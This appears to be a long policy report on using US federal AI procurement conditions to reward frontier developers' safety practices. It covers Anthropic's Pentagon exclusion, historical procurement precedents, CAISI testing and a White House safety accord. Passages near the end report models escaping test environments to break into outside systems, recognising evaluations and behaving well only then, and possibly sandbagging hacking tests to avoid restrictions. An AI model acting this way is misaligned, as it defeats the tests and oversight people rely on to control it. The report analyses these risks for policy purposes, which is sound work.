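Those habits could spread beyond the federal government. OpenAI says its expanded partnership makes about 23 million public-sector workers eligible for its discounts, most of them outside federal agencies. But several developers have made similar offers, so an employee may be used to more than one chatbot. The habit is most valuable to a developer whose product an agency has built into its daily work.

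### Contractors, classified work and reputation

A defense contractor that builds a model into a product for the Pentagon needs one the Pentagon will accept. A developer that loses federal eligibility can therefore lose sales even to companies that prefer its model. Trade associations told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that their members might have to re-engineer products to keep their Pentagon contracts, according to the court's summary judgment order in Anthropic's case.

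The effect varies by contractor. Fortune (2026) reports that Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on a single supplier of language models, and that Microsoft said it could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defense. A contractor that can easily switch models is barely affected when one developer becomes ineligible, but that developer still loses the sale.

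Access to classified work can be valuable because it is slow to obtain. Anthropic's facility clearance took 18 months of vetting, and Claude separately received high-level federal cloud security authorisations. A rival without these approvals cannot immediately take over the work. But this advantage offers only limited protection. In June 2026, less than four months after the dispute, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026).

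Federal approval might also reassure banks, hospitals and other cautious buyers, depending on whether they trust the government's safety tests. If a safety condition only required a developer to fill in a form, a bank would learn very little from the developer's compliance.

A dispute with the government can attract customers. After OpenAI announced its classified Pentagon deal, ChatGPT uninstalls rose 295% in a day and Claude downloads rose 51% over the same weekend, Quartz reports. The number of clients spending at least $1 million a year with Anthropic more than doubled after February. Most of that growth probably came from better products, since large companies rarely choose software to make a political point. But losing the government's approval does not seem to have driven away many commercial customers.

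A developer may also comply to stay on good terms with officials who can hurt it in other ways. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export restrictions on two Anthropic models, and the company disabled both models for all customers to make sure it complied. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that officials later lifted the restrictions. Such powers could make a developer more willing to accept a contract term, but the pressure would come from the threat of regulation, not from the government's spending.

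### What Anthropic said exclusion would cost

The best evidence that exclusion can cost more than a contract comes from statements Anthropic's executives gave in March 2026, when the company challenged its designation as a supply chain risk. Republic World's *Anthropic Executives Say Pentagon Blacklisting Could Hit Billions in Sales, Harm Reputation* sets out their main figures:

| Alleged loss | Estimate |
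|---|---|
| Existing and expected Pentagon contracts | Over $150 million in annual recurring revenue |
| Revenue from defense contractors and others dependent on the Pentagon | 50% to 100% |
| Expected sales linked to a partner's work for the Food and Drug Administration | Over $100 million |
| Disrupted negotiations with financial institutions | Deals worth about $180 million combined |
| Total effect on 2026 revenue | "Multiple billions of dollars" |

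Anthropic's Pentagon agreement could have paid at most $100 million a year on average. The company expected to lose "multiple billions" of dollars in revenue in 2026, which is at least 20 times as much if the phrase means $2 billion or more. One financial technology customer had already cut a planned $10 million contract to $5 million, citing the dispute.

Anthropic made these estimates as a litigant seeking an emergency order, and it had to show that it would suffer serious harm without one. The total also depended on how many customers would take the broadest view of Defense Secretary Hegseth's ban on doing business with the company, which the California court later struck down. The D.C. Circuit was less persuaded by the figures. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the court expected Anthropic to "suffer some irreparable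 harm" but still refused to pause the designation it was reviewing.

Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $17 billion in the third, so any loss was small beside its growth. That doesn't settle the question, because the California court blocked the government's broader actions within a month, and nobody knows what Anthropic would have earned without the dispute. In its October prospectus, the company still warned that it "may experience material revenue losses" from the February actions.

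Unnamed insiders predicted a far larger loss, telling Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that a lasting exclusion would cost Anthropic tens of billions of dollars in direct and indirect contracts over the coming years. Agencies had committed only $7.2 billion to all AI suppliers, so this estimate seems too high unless federal demand grows enormously or most of the loss comes from private customers.

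An ordinary safety condition would probably do less damage than Anthropic's exclusion. A developer that failed it would be ineligible for some contracts, but officials would not call it a threat to national security or tell other companies to stop dealing with it. The Anthropic figures are therefore closer to an upper limit than to a forecast of what a developer would lose by refusing a safety condition, although a bank might worry more about a failed security test than about a political dispute.

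### Developers and models beyond the government's reach

For a developer that does not sell to the government and has no plans to, F is zero. I is also close to zero unless its customers do federal work. A procurement condition gives that company no reason to change, however dangerous its models are.

This limit matters for competition as well as safety. Cost-conscious customers are increasingly turning to Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to Semafor's *OpenAI annual revenue set to top $40 billion* (2026). These companies have little or no US federal business to lose. If an American developer raised its prices to pay for complying with a condition, some of its customers might move to suppliers the condition does not cover.

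A condition on the products agencies buy also does not cover a model that a developer keeps for its own use, though such a model could be among the most dangerous. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and says the company believes it will lose to rivals if it fails at this. A model doing that research could cause harm before the company released it, for example if someone stole its weights.

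The government could try to cover internal models by requiring company-wide testing from any developer that sells it other products. But that condition would have a weak legal link to the purchase, and officials would struggle to check compliance on systems they have never used. It would also be expensive for the developer, because delaying an internal research model could hold back every later product that depends on its work. The developer could avoid that expense by giving up its federal contracts.

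## Have purchasing conditions changed suppliers' behaviour before?

Purchasing conditions have sometimes changed suppliers' behaviour. When Californian cities required public buildings to meet a green standard, private builders adopted it too, and hiring duties on federal contractors once had effects that outlasted the contracts. Federal security conditions are the closest parallel to an AI safety rule, and their record is worse. The Trump administration withdrew one in January 2026 and suspended the main part of another in July, and there is little evidence on whether either had made suppliers more secure.

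### Green buildings in California

LEED is a standard for environmentally friendly buildings, created by the nonprofit US Green Building Council. Some Californian cities required their own new buildings to meet it. *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) compared how often private developers adopted LEED in these cities and in similar cities without such a rule. Private adoption rose in the cities with a rule, although the rule did not apply to private developers.

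The rules also led suppliers to invest in green-building expertise, according to *Public Procurement and the Private Supply of Green Buildings*, an NBER summary of the research. The standard may have spread because an architect who learns LEED to design a city library can then offer it to the owner of an office block, who no longer has to search for a specialist.

A city that passes a green-building rule probably has greener residents and developers than its neighbours, and some of them would have chosen LEED anyway. Comparing similar cities reduces that problem but cannot remove it. The study also measures how many buildings adopted the standard, not how much energy they saved.

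In AI, the closest equivalent to the architect is an outside auditor or testing company. If federal contracts gave such companies steady work, they could add staff and improve their methods. Developers with no federal customers could then hire these auditors too, but would still need their own reason to pay for an audit, such as a demand from investors or a large customer.

### Hiring duties on federal contractors

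*The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (Miller, 2017) estimates the effect of Executive Order 11246, the affirmative action order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. It uses the fact that workplaces came under the order at different times and many later left it. In the first five years, the order raised the black share of a workplace's employees by an average of 0.8 percentage points.

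The share kept growing at a similar pace after the workplace left the programme. Miller argues that this was partly because the order had led employers to screen applicants better. Employers have little reason to drop a better screening method when a contract ends.

Other researchers have found much smaller gains. Fidan Ana Kurtulus, an economist at the University of Massachusetts, compared contractors with non-contractors and found a gain of under 0.1 percentage points, which could disappear within four years. The Richmond Fed's *Research Spotlight* gives Miller's explanation for the difference between the estimates. If former contractors keep hiring more black employees, including them in the comparison group hides the effect researchers are trying to measure. This is a good reason to prefer Miller's estimate for the period he studied.

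A Census Bureau working paper, *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?* (2022), found that winning a federal contract had no effect on hiring for any minority group between 2000 and 2014. Its method was modelled on Miller's, so the choice of comparison group probably does not explain why its result differs from Miller's. Enforcement may have weakened, or most large employers may already have adopted the better screening methods by then. In either case, the condition stayed in force for years after it had stopped changing employers' behaviour.

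### Airbags in government cars

In the mid-1980s, when very few American cars had airbags, GSA bought 5,000 Ford Tempos with driver's airbags. It bought another 1,500 two model years later, and the Pentagon bought 300. Ford was the only company to bid for the first order. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator, covered the extra cost of that order, an estimated $1,050 a car according to GAO's *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects*, or about $5.3 million in total. The supplier had to test the airbags before delivery, and NHTSA agreed to check the results.

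By 1989 the airbags in these cars and in a group of police vehicles had gone off in 167 crashes. NHTSA (1989) knew of none that had failed to work as designed. Two had gone off without a crash, injuring no one. Ford had meanwhile begun offering airbags as an option on ordinary Tempos.

GSA's purchases probably helped airbags spread by showing that they worked on real roads, but nobody can separate their effect from that of a regulation issued shortly before the first deliveries. In July 1984, three months before those deliveries, the transportation secretary ordered car makers to fit all vehicles with driver's airbags or automatic seat belts by 1989, according to Automotive Fleet's *An Estimated 15,000 Saved by Airbags in Last 20 Years* (2004). The order gave every manufacturer a legal reason to develop one or the other.

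The government also covered the supplier's cost of adding the safety feature. It could do the same with AI by paying a developer for extra testing, but the benefit would be harder to demonstrate. A few thousand cars have enough crashes in five years to produce a convincing record, whereas a test that stops a model from helping someone build a biological weapon produces no comparable data.

### The Pentagon's cybersecurity certification

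Since 2017, defense contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information (officially "controlled unclassified information") have had to follow a federal security standard, NIST SP 800-171. Its 110 requirements include two-factor login and staff training. For eight years the Pentagon largely relied on contractors to report their own compliance, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS.

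Many of those reports were wrong. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2019) describes deficiencies at nine contractors, including failures to enforce strong passwords and fix network weaknesses. In 2022 the inspector general reviewed 10 research contractors and found all of them in violation. These samples are small, but the results are bad enough that a larger one would probably also have shown widespread problems.

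The threat of fraud suits did not stop contractors from misreporting their compliance, whether through dishonesty or carelessness. *Your SPRS Score Is a First Impression* (2026), by the security vendor DTC Inc., describes how the contractor MORSE Corp claimed a cybersecurity score of 104 out of 110 when its actual score was −142. MORSE paid $4.6 million to settle a False Claims Act case.

Congress told the Pentagon to build a stronger framework, and the result was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which makes the right level of certification a condition of winning a contract. It added almost no new security duties for most contractors. What it changed was who checks them:

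| Level | Who needs it | Security requirements | Original plan for checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contractors with basic contract information | 15 | Self-assessment every year |
| 2 | Contractors with controlled unclassified information | 110 | Outside assessment every three years if the information is defense-related, otherwise self-assessment |
| 3 | Contractors with the most critical information of this kind | 134 | Assessment by Pentagon staff every three years |

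An outside assessor reads the company's policies and technical records, interviews employees and tests some of the security measures. The Pentagon began by requiring companies to assess themselves in November 2025 and planned to require outside assessment widely a year later.

The Pentagon's cybersecurity certification programme had few assessors. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) counted 92 approved assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors in December 2025, and warned that the Pentagon had no documented plan for a shortage. Officials said they could issue waivers, but GAO replied that frequent waivers could undermine the programme's purpose of verifying compliance.

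The supply of assessors then grew quickly. By August 2026 there were over 110 organisations and 1,100 assessors, according to The Cyber AB (2026), the nonprofit that accredits them. About 2,000 contractors had earned a Level 2 certificate since early 2025. But roughly 80,000 contractors need Level 2, according to ExecutiveGov, so only about 2.5% had a certificate.

The DoD Inspector General (2025) also audited how the Pentagon authorised the assessors, and made 10 recommendations. One was to confirm that every assessment organisation had met all 12 entry requirements before it could start work, according to the law firm article *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting heightening compliance risks*.

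### Why the Pentagon suspended outside assessment

The Pentagon suspended the outside assessments on 13 July 2026, four months before they were due to begin in earnest. The Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) blames "prohibitive compliance costs" for driving innovative companies out of defense work.

Estimates of those costs vary with what they include. The Pentagon had estimated that a first outside assessment would cost a small company about $102,000, including $31,000 for the assessor. That estimate assumes that the company already meets the 110 requirements, as its contracts oblige it to. The Small Business Administration, a federal agency that represents small firms, included the cost of meeting them. SBA (2026) estimated a total of about $593,800 for a company that needs an outside assessment and $388,600 for one that can assess itself.

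By the agency's figures, about two-thirds of the cost remains after the suspension, because contractors must still meet the standard. A small company saves more than a third only if it skips some of the work because no inspector will check it. There is some sign of this risk in Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*, which says that contractors have been reporting higher scores while admitting that these may be inaccurate.

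The Department of War delayed the next stage. Its *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures* also told officials to remove outside-assessment terms from open solicitations, and from existing contracts before the next renewal. Contractors that had paid early for a certificate lost much of their advantage over rivals that had waited, so more companies may wait the next time the department announces a deadline.

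More than half of the about 1,100 responses to the Pentagon's review supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). That is unsurprising, since many came from the companies that would have had to pay. The Cyber AB has the opposite interest, because its role depends on outside assessment, but it admitted that its own self-assessments had been less rigorous than the outside assessment it later went through. It blamed a conflict of interest that any company would share, because staff who report a security gap may be reporting their own failure.

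By late October the Pentagon's task force had outlined short- and medium-term reforms, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The security standards Congress ordered for the Pentagon's AI suppliers will involve the same choice between trusting a company's word and paying someone to check it.

### Cloud authorisation and the software form

FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services for government data, also affects defense contractors, who must generally store controlled information with an approved service or one that meets an equivalent standard. The Cyber AB complains that contractors struggle to tell whether a provider's approval is valid. If a provider has no approval, contractors must review extensive evidence themselves. Many will presumably pick a provider from the approved list, which favours companies that have already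 paid for approval.

The Cyber AB uses a government edition of Microsoft's cloud, which it calls "extremely expensive". It wants the Pentagon to accept good commercial security certificates as well, so that contractors have more services to choose from. One small customer's experience is weak evidence of typical costs, but it shows that a supplier can respond to a federal security condition by building a separate government product and charging more for it. In that case, the condition may not make other customers any safer.

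The secure software attestation was more like an AI safety rule, because it concerned how a company develops its product. In September 2022 OMB told agencies to collect statements from software producers that they followed certain secure development practices. The White House approved a standard form in March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*. Companies could attest to their own practices without an outside assessor.

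OMB withdrew the requirement on 23 January 2026, 22 months after the form appeared, and called the process "unproven and burdensome" (Mayer Brown, *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda*, 2026). The administration had already dropped a plan to write the form into the FAR (Crowell & Moring, *Software De-Simplified*, 2026). Each agency can now set its own requirements (Inside Government Contracts, *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement*), so a company that sells to ten agencies could face ten different sets.

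Steve Lipner, who runs the industry group SAFECode, disputes that the form was a heavy burden. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, he writes that any company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the requirements. His main concern was that the form covered too few practices. But if careful companies could sign without changing anything, the form was useful only if it made careless companies improve. It is fair to call that effect "unproven", but much less fair to call the form "burdensome".

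### When does a condition spread beyond government sales?

These cases suggest that a condition spreads more easily when a supplier uses the same process for all its customers, can follow a clear standard, faces an outside check and expects the rule to last. Five or six cases can't prove that these factors matter, and the case with the best evidence of spillover, green building, did not involve a shared product. The list can still help identify where an AI condition would be likely to fail.

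Frontier developers often sell one model to everybody, so a federal condition on the model itself should also affect other customers. But a developer can give the government its own filters and instructions, and a condition that covers only those may not reach anyone else. Defense contractors can similarly keep controlled information on a separate, well-protected network and leave their other computers unchanged.

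| What the contract requires | Can the developer do it for the government alone? |
|---|---|
| Stricter filters or different standing instructions | Yes, without touching the public product |
| Protection for the copy of the model on a government network | Yes |
| Protection for every copy of the model's weights | No, because the public product runs on some of those copies |
| Training the model to refuse to help with weapons | Only by maintaining a separate version of the model |
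| Tests for dangerous capabilities before the model's first release | No, if the government buys the same underlying model |

A separate network protects a contractor's secret documents as long as nobody keeps a copy elsewhere. But an AI developer must keep copies of its model's weights elsewhere to serve its other customers, and a thief needs only the worst-guarded one. A security condition limited to the government's copy would therefore do little even for the government, if it worries that a rival state could obtain the model.

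LEED gave builders a clear definition of a green building, and contractors have a list of 110 security requirements. Even that list left gaps, and the Cyber AB found so little guidance on how much detail to put in its documents that it wrote more than it needed. An AI contract could borrow much of its security wording from standards like this one. A requirement to "test for dangerous capabilities" is far vaguer. It could mean weeks of work by outside biologists or an afternoon of questions from the developer's own staff, and a developer that wanted to comply cheaply would choose the second.

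The Pentagon's experience is strong evidence against relying on self-assessment, and the problems that stopped outside assessment would be much smaller in AI. There are only a handful of frontier developers, compared with 80,000 defense contractors. A $600,000 bill can push a small machine shop out of defense work, but it would be negligible for a company with billions of dollars in revenue. Drafters could keep these problems small by applying the condition only to developers of the most capable models, so that small software firms have no reason to campaign against it.

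The timing of assessments is a bigger obstacle than their cost. A Level 2 certificate generally lasts three years, and the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, already thinks the programme relies too much on checks at a single point in time. An assessor could reasonably check a developer's security once a year, because its buildings, staff rules and networks change slowly, but test results would go out of date with each new model.

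Assessors trained and hired because they expected work from November 2026. The Cyber AB warned that the assessors would probably not survive another long pause while the Pentagon rewrites its rules. AI testing companies would face the same risk if their business depended on a federal condition that the current administration or the next could drop.

Miller's results offer some hope for a temporary condition, because employers kept their better screening methods after the duty ended. Some AI safety work is similar. Secure servers and automated testing software cost less to keep than to build, and they have other uses. But a developer loses sales every time it holds back a finished model for outside testing, so that is probably the first practice it would abandon if the government dropped the condition.

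## Which federal safety tests could a contract rely on?

Federal officials already examine some frontier models before public release, but none of the current arrangements gives an ordinary contracting officer a clear reason to accept or reject a developer. CAISI's tests come closest, because CAISI is a government body with technical skill and already has an agreement with GSA. An accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 covers more of what a developer does, but it has no agreed standard and no penalty.

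The official buying the department's chatbot would need a test result for the version of the model on offer and a way to tell whether it was good. The official would also need permission to see and cite the result, because schedule buyers must judge quotations on the basis they announced. An official who rejects a developer over a test that nobody may discuss will struggle to defend the decision if the developer protests.

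| Arrangement | Is there a pass mark? | Who judges? | Can a contracting officer use the result? | Does federal business depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements with developers | None known | CAISI | Only if CAISI or the developer shares it | No |
| CAISI's memorandum with GSA | None known | CAISI and GSA | Possibly, since it concerns purchasing | Not as far as is known |
| June order and August framework | A classified threshold decides which models qualify for review, but no standard for passing is known | Security agencies | Not in an ordinary civilian purchase | No formal link |
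| September accord | No | The company, an auditor it hires and its board | Only if the company shares the auditor's report | No |

### CAISI's agreements with five developers

CAISI began as the AI Safety Institute, which signed its first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. It kept testing models after the Trump administration renamed it, though at the time it looked likely to turn from safety to speeding up AI development. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to match the Commerce secretary's instructions and President Trump's AI action plan.

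The agreements let CAISI evaluate a model before its public release, assess it again afterwards and do related research. Officials want to understand how a model could affect national security before it reaches the market. Because CAISI tests the developer's main product, every customer could benefit if the developer fixes what CAISI finds. But as Axios describes them, the agreements don't give CAISI the power to block a model.

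What a test reveals depends on the access the developer gives testers. Testing the public version, with its filters, shows whether an ordinary user could extract instructions for a weapon, while testing the model without its filters shows what a thief could do with stolen weights. A contract that relied on CAISI's results would have to specify which test, because a developer could do well on one and badly on the other.

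CAISI has published an evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that lets anyone download its models. A company that gives CAISI an unreleased model will want more discretion, since a public report could expose trade secrets or unfixed weaknesses. But a buyer cannot use a result that only CAISI and the developer can see. OMB's rescinded 2024 memorandum on buying AI offered a sensible compromise by letting agencies accept the institute's reports as part of a supplier's test documents.

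Federal business has not depended on these agreements so far. Google and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work by the end of April 2026, before they signed with CAISI. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic even though the company had worked with the institute since 2024.

Relying on CAISI would also mean trusting its independence. Its director, Chris Fall, replaced Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee who was reportedly pushed out after four days in the job. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which imposed export restrictions on two Anthropic models in June. A developer might reasonably worry that a bad result in a voluntary test would lead to restrictions on its sales. That worry could lead the developer to take the test more seriously or to give CAISI less access.

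### CAISI's memorandum with GSA

In March 2026 CAISI signed a memorandum with GSA on evaluating AI for federal purchase. GSA's AI clause lets the government test the models it buys, but some agencies lack staff who can design a test or interpret the results. CAISI could do that work once for the whole catalogue.

How much this would reward safety depends on what CAISI evaluates. It could check whether a chatbot answers policy questions accurately and keeps personal data private, which would help the department choose a good product. It could also check whether the underlying model helps with biological weapons or hacking. Only the second test would give developers a reason to look for dangerous capabilities before they release a model to the public.

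It is unclear whether GSA has yet used a CAISI result to choose between suppliers, or whether a developer that refused a test would lose its place in the catalogue. GSA could start by giving buyers CAISI's results in a common format. Buyers could then use the results to compare quotations without an agreed pass mark.

### The June order and its 30 days

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of some frontier models before release. According to Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026), the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified benchmark to identify models with advanced cyber capabilities. A model that reaches the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before release.

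The government will also ask developers to help choose partners who get early access to protect critical infrastructure. A model that is good at finding software flaws helps attackers as well as defenders, so it makes sense to let power companies and banks look for flaws in their own software first. The order directs the Treasury to set up a voluntary clearinghouse for finding flaws and distributing fixes.

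That purpose makes the review awkward to use in a contract. The threshold identifies models that deserve attention, so a model above it has not failed anything. U.S. Cyber Command might want the model because it scored high. The benchmark also measures only hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at breaking into computers would apparently not be covered.

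Delaying a major model is expensive, but joining the review may add little delay, because the government can use much of its 30 days while the developer finishes its own checks. Early access could also help military buyers. The Pentagon wants new models within 30 days of public release, so if the NSA shared what it had learned, the Pentagon's testers could have up to 60 days instead of 30.

### Is the review really voluntary?

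The testing is voluntary on paper. The order forbids officials to create a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. The legal commentary site Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created one without authority from an existing or new statute, and that courts would immediately block an attempt.

Events later that month made the review look less voluntary. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a think tank essay, argues that the order in practice created an involuntary preapproval system. It cites the administration's decision to revoke public access to Anthropic's Fable model over security fears, and OpenAI's decision to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of US companies at the government's request. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that it would first release the models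 only to organisations the government had vetted, under pressure from the administration.

These two cases show that officials can hold back a model when they want to, but not that either model failed a benchmark. Both came before the administration had finished the framework for the reviews. In Fable's case, the pressure apparently came through export restrictions. Just Security is probably right that a court would strike down a formal licence requirement, but a developer that gives in to an informal request doesn't challenge it in court.

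Being unable to release a model is far worse for a developer than losing federal customers. A developer that fears officials will hold back its model already has a strong reason to cooperate, and a contract condition would add little. Informal pressure, though, gives developers little information about what officials want. If a developer does not know why officials held back a rival's model, it cannot tell which safety work would help it avoid the same outcome.

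### The framework that stayed secret

The administration finished the framework in early August. A White House official confirmed this on 3 August and said industry partners would discuss it at the White House the next day, but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) adds that the White House did not disclose the testing metrics or when companies would begin using the framework.

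The White House framework for testing AI models was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The latest clear evidence is from 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described it as still unreleased. Conner lists basic questions that remained unsettled, including which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

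Some secrecy is sensible, because developers could train their models to score high or low on the NSA's hacking problems if the agency published them. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the benchmarks classified but publishing a screen, based on computing power or capability, that developers could use to check whether a review applies to them. That would be a clear improvement, and a contract could refer to the published screen.

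Without it, the framework is almost useless for civilian purchases. The department cannot announce a selection factor that neither its own staff nor the bidders may read. An intelligence agency could use a classified result more easily, because cleared officials and bidders can discuss it.

Secrecy also raises a competition problem. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies that had read the framework by September were large, and that the preview largely excluded open-source developers. A coalition from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework. If agencies gave credit for passing the review, a smaller developer could object that its rivals had seen the rules and it had not. The agency would then have to justify the restriction under competition law, and would find it hard to explain why it needed to keep the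 rules from some bidders.

### The September accord and its four layers

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump has told agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISI, did not sign. Meta and Nvidia signed but were not among the five developers with CAISI agreements in May. An agency that wanted to favour companies taking part in federal safety efforts would therefore get a different list depending on whether it used the accord or the CAISI agreements.

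The one-page industry accord, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is described in *Trump Signs 'Super Intelligence' Executive Order, Industry Accord* (Edwards, 2026). It makes each company responsible for the safety of its own technology and calls for four layers of controls and audits.

1. The company's internal controls should detect this. They monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment, with a focus on cyber, biological and chemical risks.
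2. A separate internal team checks that the monitoring worked and that someone fixed the problem.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The example is realistic. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) links the accord's language on hacking to incidents three signers had already disclosed. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta reported models that reached beyond their test environments.

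The board committee may be the most useful layer. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the *New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, the problem was that the company's leaders did not act on their own staff's warnings. A committee that hears from those staff directly would make warnings harder to ignore, provided its members are willing to overrule the chief executive.

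The accord covers more developer-level practices than any federal contract term so far. Because monitoring starts during training, the monitoring should include unreleased models, which are hard to cover with a procurement condition. However, none of the four layers, as Edwards describes them, requires a company to protect its model weights from theft.

The outside audit is limited because the auditor checks only whether the company's own controls work. A company that promises to test thoroughly for biological risks and sometimes fails could get a worse report than a company that promises a quick check and always does it. Financial auditors avoid much of this problem by measuring every company's accounts against the same published rules. The six companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards for AI safety, but until they finish, different companies' audit reports will not be comparable.

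A contracting officer could still use a single report as evidence for the finding that a developer is responsible, but could not determine from it whether the model on offer is dangerous.

### What happens if a signer does not comply?

Breaching the accord has very few legal consequences and doesn't lead to a fine or loss of contracts. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino notes, and Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. A developer would risk a fraud claim only if it also made a false statement about its compliance to get federal money, for example in a bid. Otherwise it risks bad publicity and perhaps a tougher law, since the accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations.

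Basu reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as a success and said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

Since then the administration has added some pressure. In early October Trump set up a task force to put the accord into practice (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The task force has also given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A company can meet that deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, so most of the audits will presumably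 come in 2027.

The task force could also help create the missing standard. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. In finance, a body of this kind writes rules for brokers and can fine or expel them. If an AI version had similar powers and published its rules, agencies would have a standard to cite and someone other than the developer to judge whether it had been met. But the companies that wrote the rules would have an interest in keeping them easy to meet.

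Congress could provide a firmer standard. Three bills before it in December would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, which would evaluate advanced AI and could block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues describe one of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, as a full licensing system that would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Under such a system, the purchasing department could simply check whether the government had approved the model. But a contract would then have little left to reward, because every developer would need approval to release a model at all.

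### Did companies join to protect their contracts?

Contracts were probably part of the reason. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026), published on the defense news site Defense One the day after the August meeting, describes technology giants pitching ideas to "keep federal contracts flowing". This suggests that the companies connected safety talks with federal sales even though no rule linked them. However, this is a journalist's description of their motives, published almost two months before the accord.

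This explanation fits the signers' circumstances only loosely. Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI's owner, SpaceX, had deals for the Pentagon's classified networks, so they had government business to protect. Meta was not on the Pentagon's list of these deals, and Anthropic signed while the Pentagon was excluding it. Anthropic may have hoped to repair the relationship or secure the new GSA agreement it announced four weeks later.

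All six also had reasons to sign that were unrelated to federal sales. Several had just disclosed embarrassing incidents, and the accord let them promise improvements without accepting new rules. After June, every developer also knew that the government could interfere with a release. These motives seem strong enough on their own to explain the signatures, particularly since federal sales are a small part of the largest developers' revenue.

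### What a test can miss

Even a well-run test can mislead a buyer. Frontier models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, perhaps because a scenario is too tidy or its people and companies are obviously invented. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. This matters most for tests of behaviour, such as whether a model follows its instructions when nobody seems to be watching. It matters less for tests of ability, because recognising a test doesn't help a model solve a hard hacking problem. But a model could deliberately do badly on such a problem if it had learned that high scores bring restrictions.

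Testers can reduce the problem by keeping their questions secret, basing scenarios on real work and continuing to monitor the model after release. CAISI's right to assess models after release is therefore valuable, but a contract that accepted one pre-release result as final would make no use of it.

A low score is also weaker evidence than a high one. A model that solves a problem has shown that it can, but it may fail because the tester prompted it badly or gave it poor tools, and a more skilled user could succeed later. A finding of no dangerous capability therefore depends on how hard the testers tried, so a buyer should ask how long they had and what access they got.

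Results also go out of date. The developer may change the model after the test, or an agency may connect it to email and databases that the testers never used. A contract would need to name the version tested and specify which changes require a new test, because retesting after every small update would keep the model in 30-day review indefinitely.

Finally, testing can cause harm, as it did in the cases Anthropic reported. Paying for more tests of dangerous capabilities creates more occasions on which a model might escape the test environment, so a contract that does this should require the developer or testing company to keep that environment properly isolated.

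## How would a safety eligibility rule be written, and where could it fail?

In May 2026 an advocacy group asked President Trump to give federal contracts only to frontier developers whose models pass a safety review. Most parts of such a rule are fairly easy to write. The hardest choice is whether a developer that releases a failing model loses only federal sales of that model or all its federal business. If it loses only federal sales of that model, it has almost no reason to delay the public release.

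### The May proposal and its rivals

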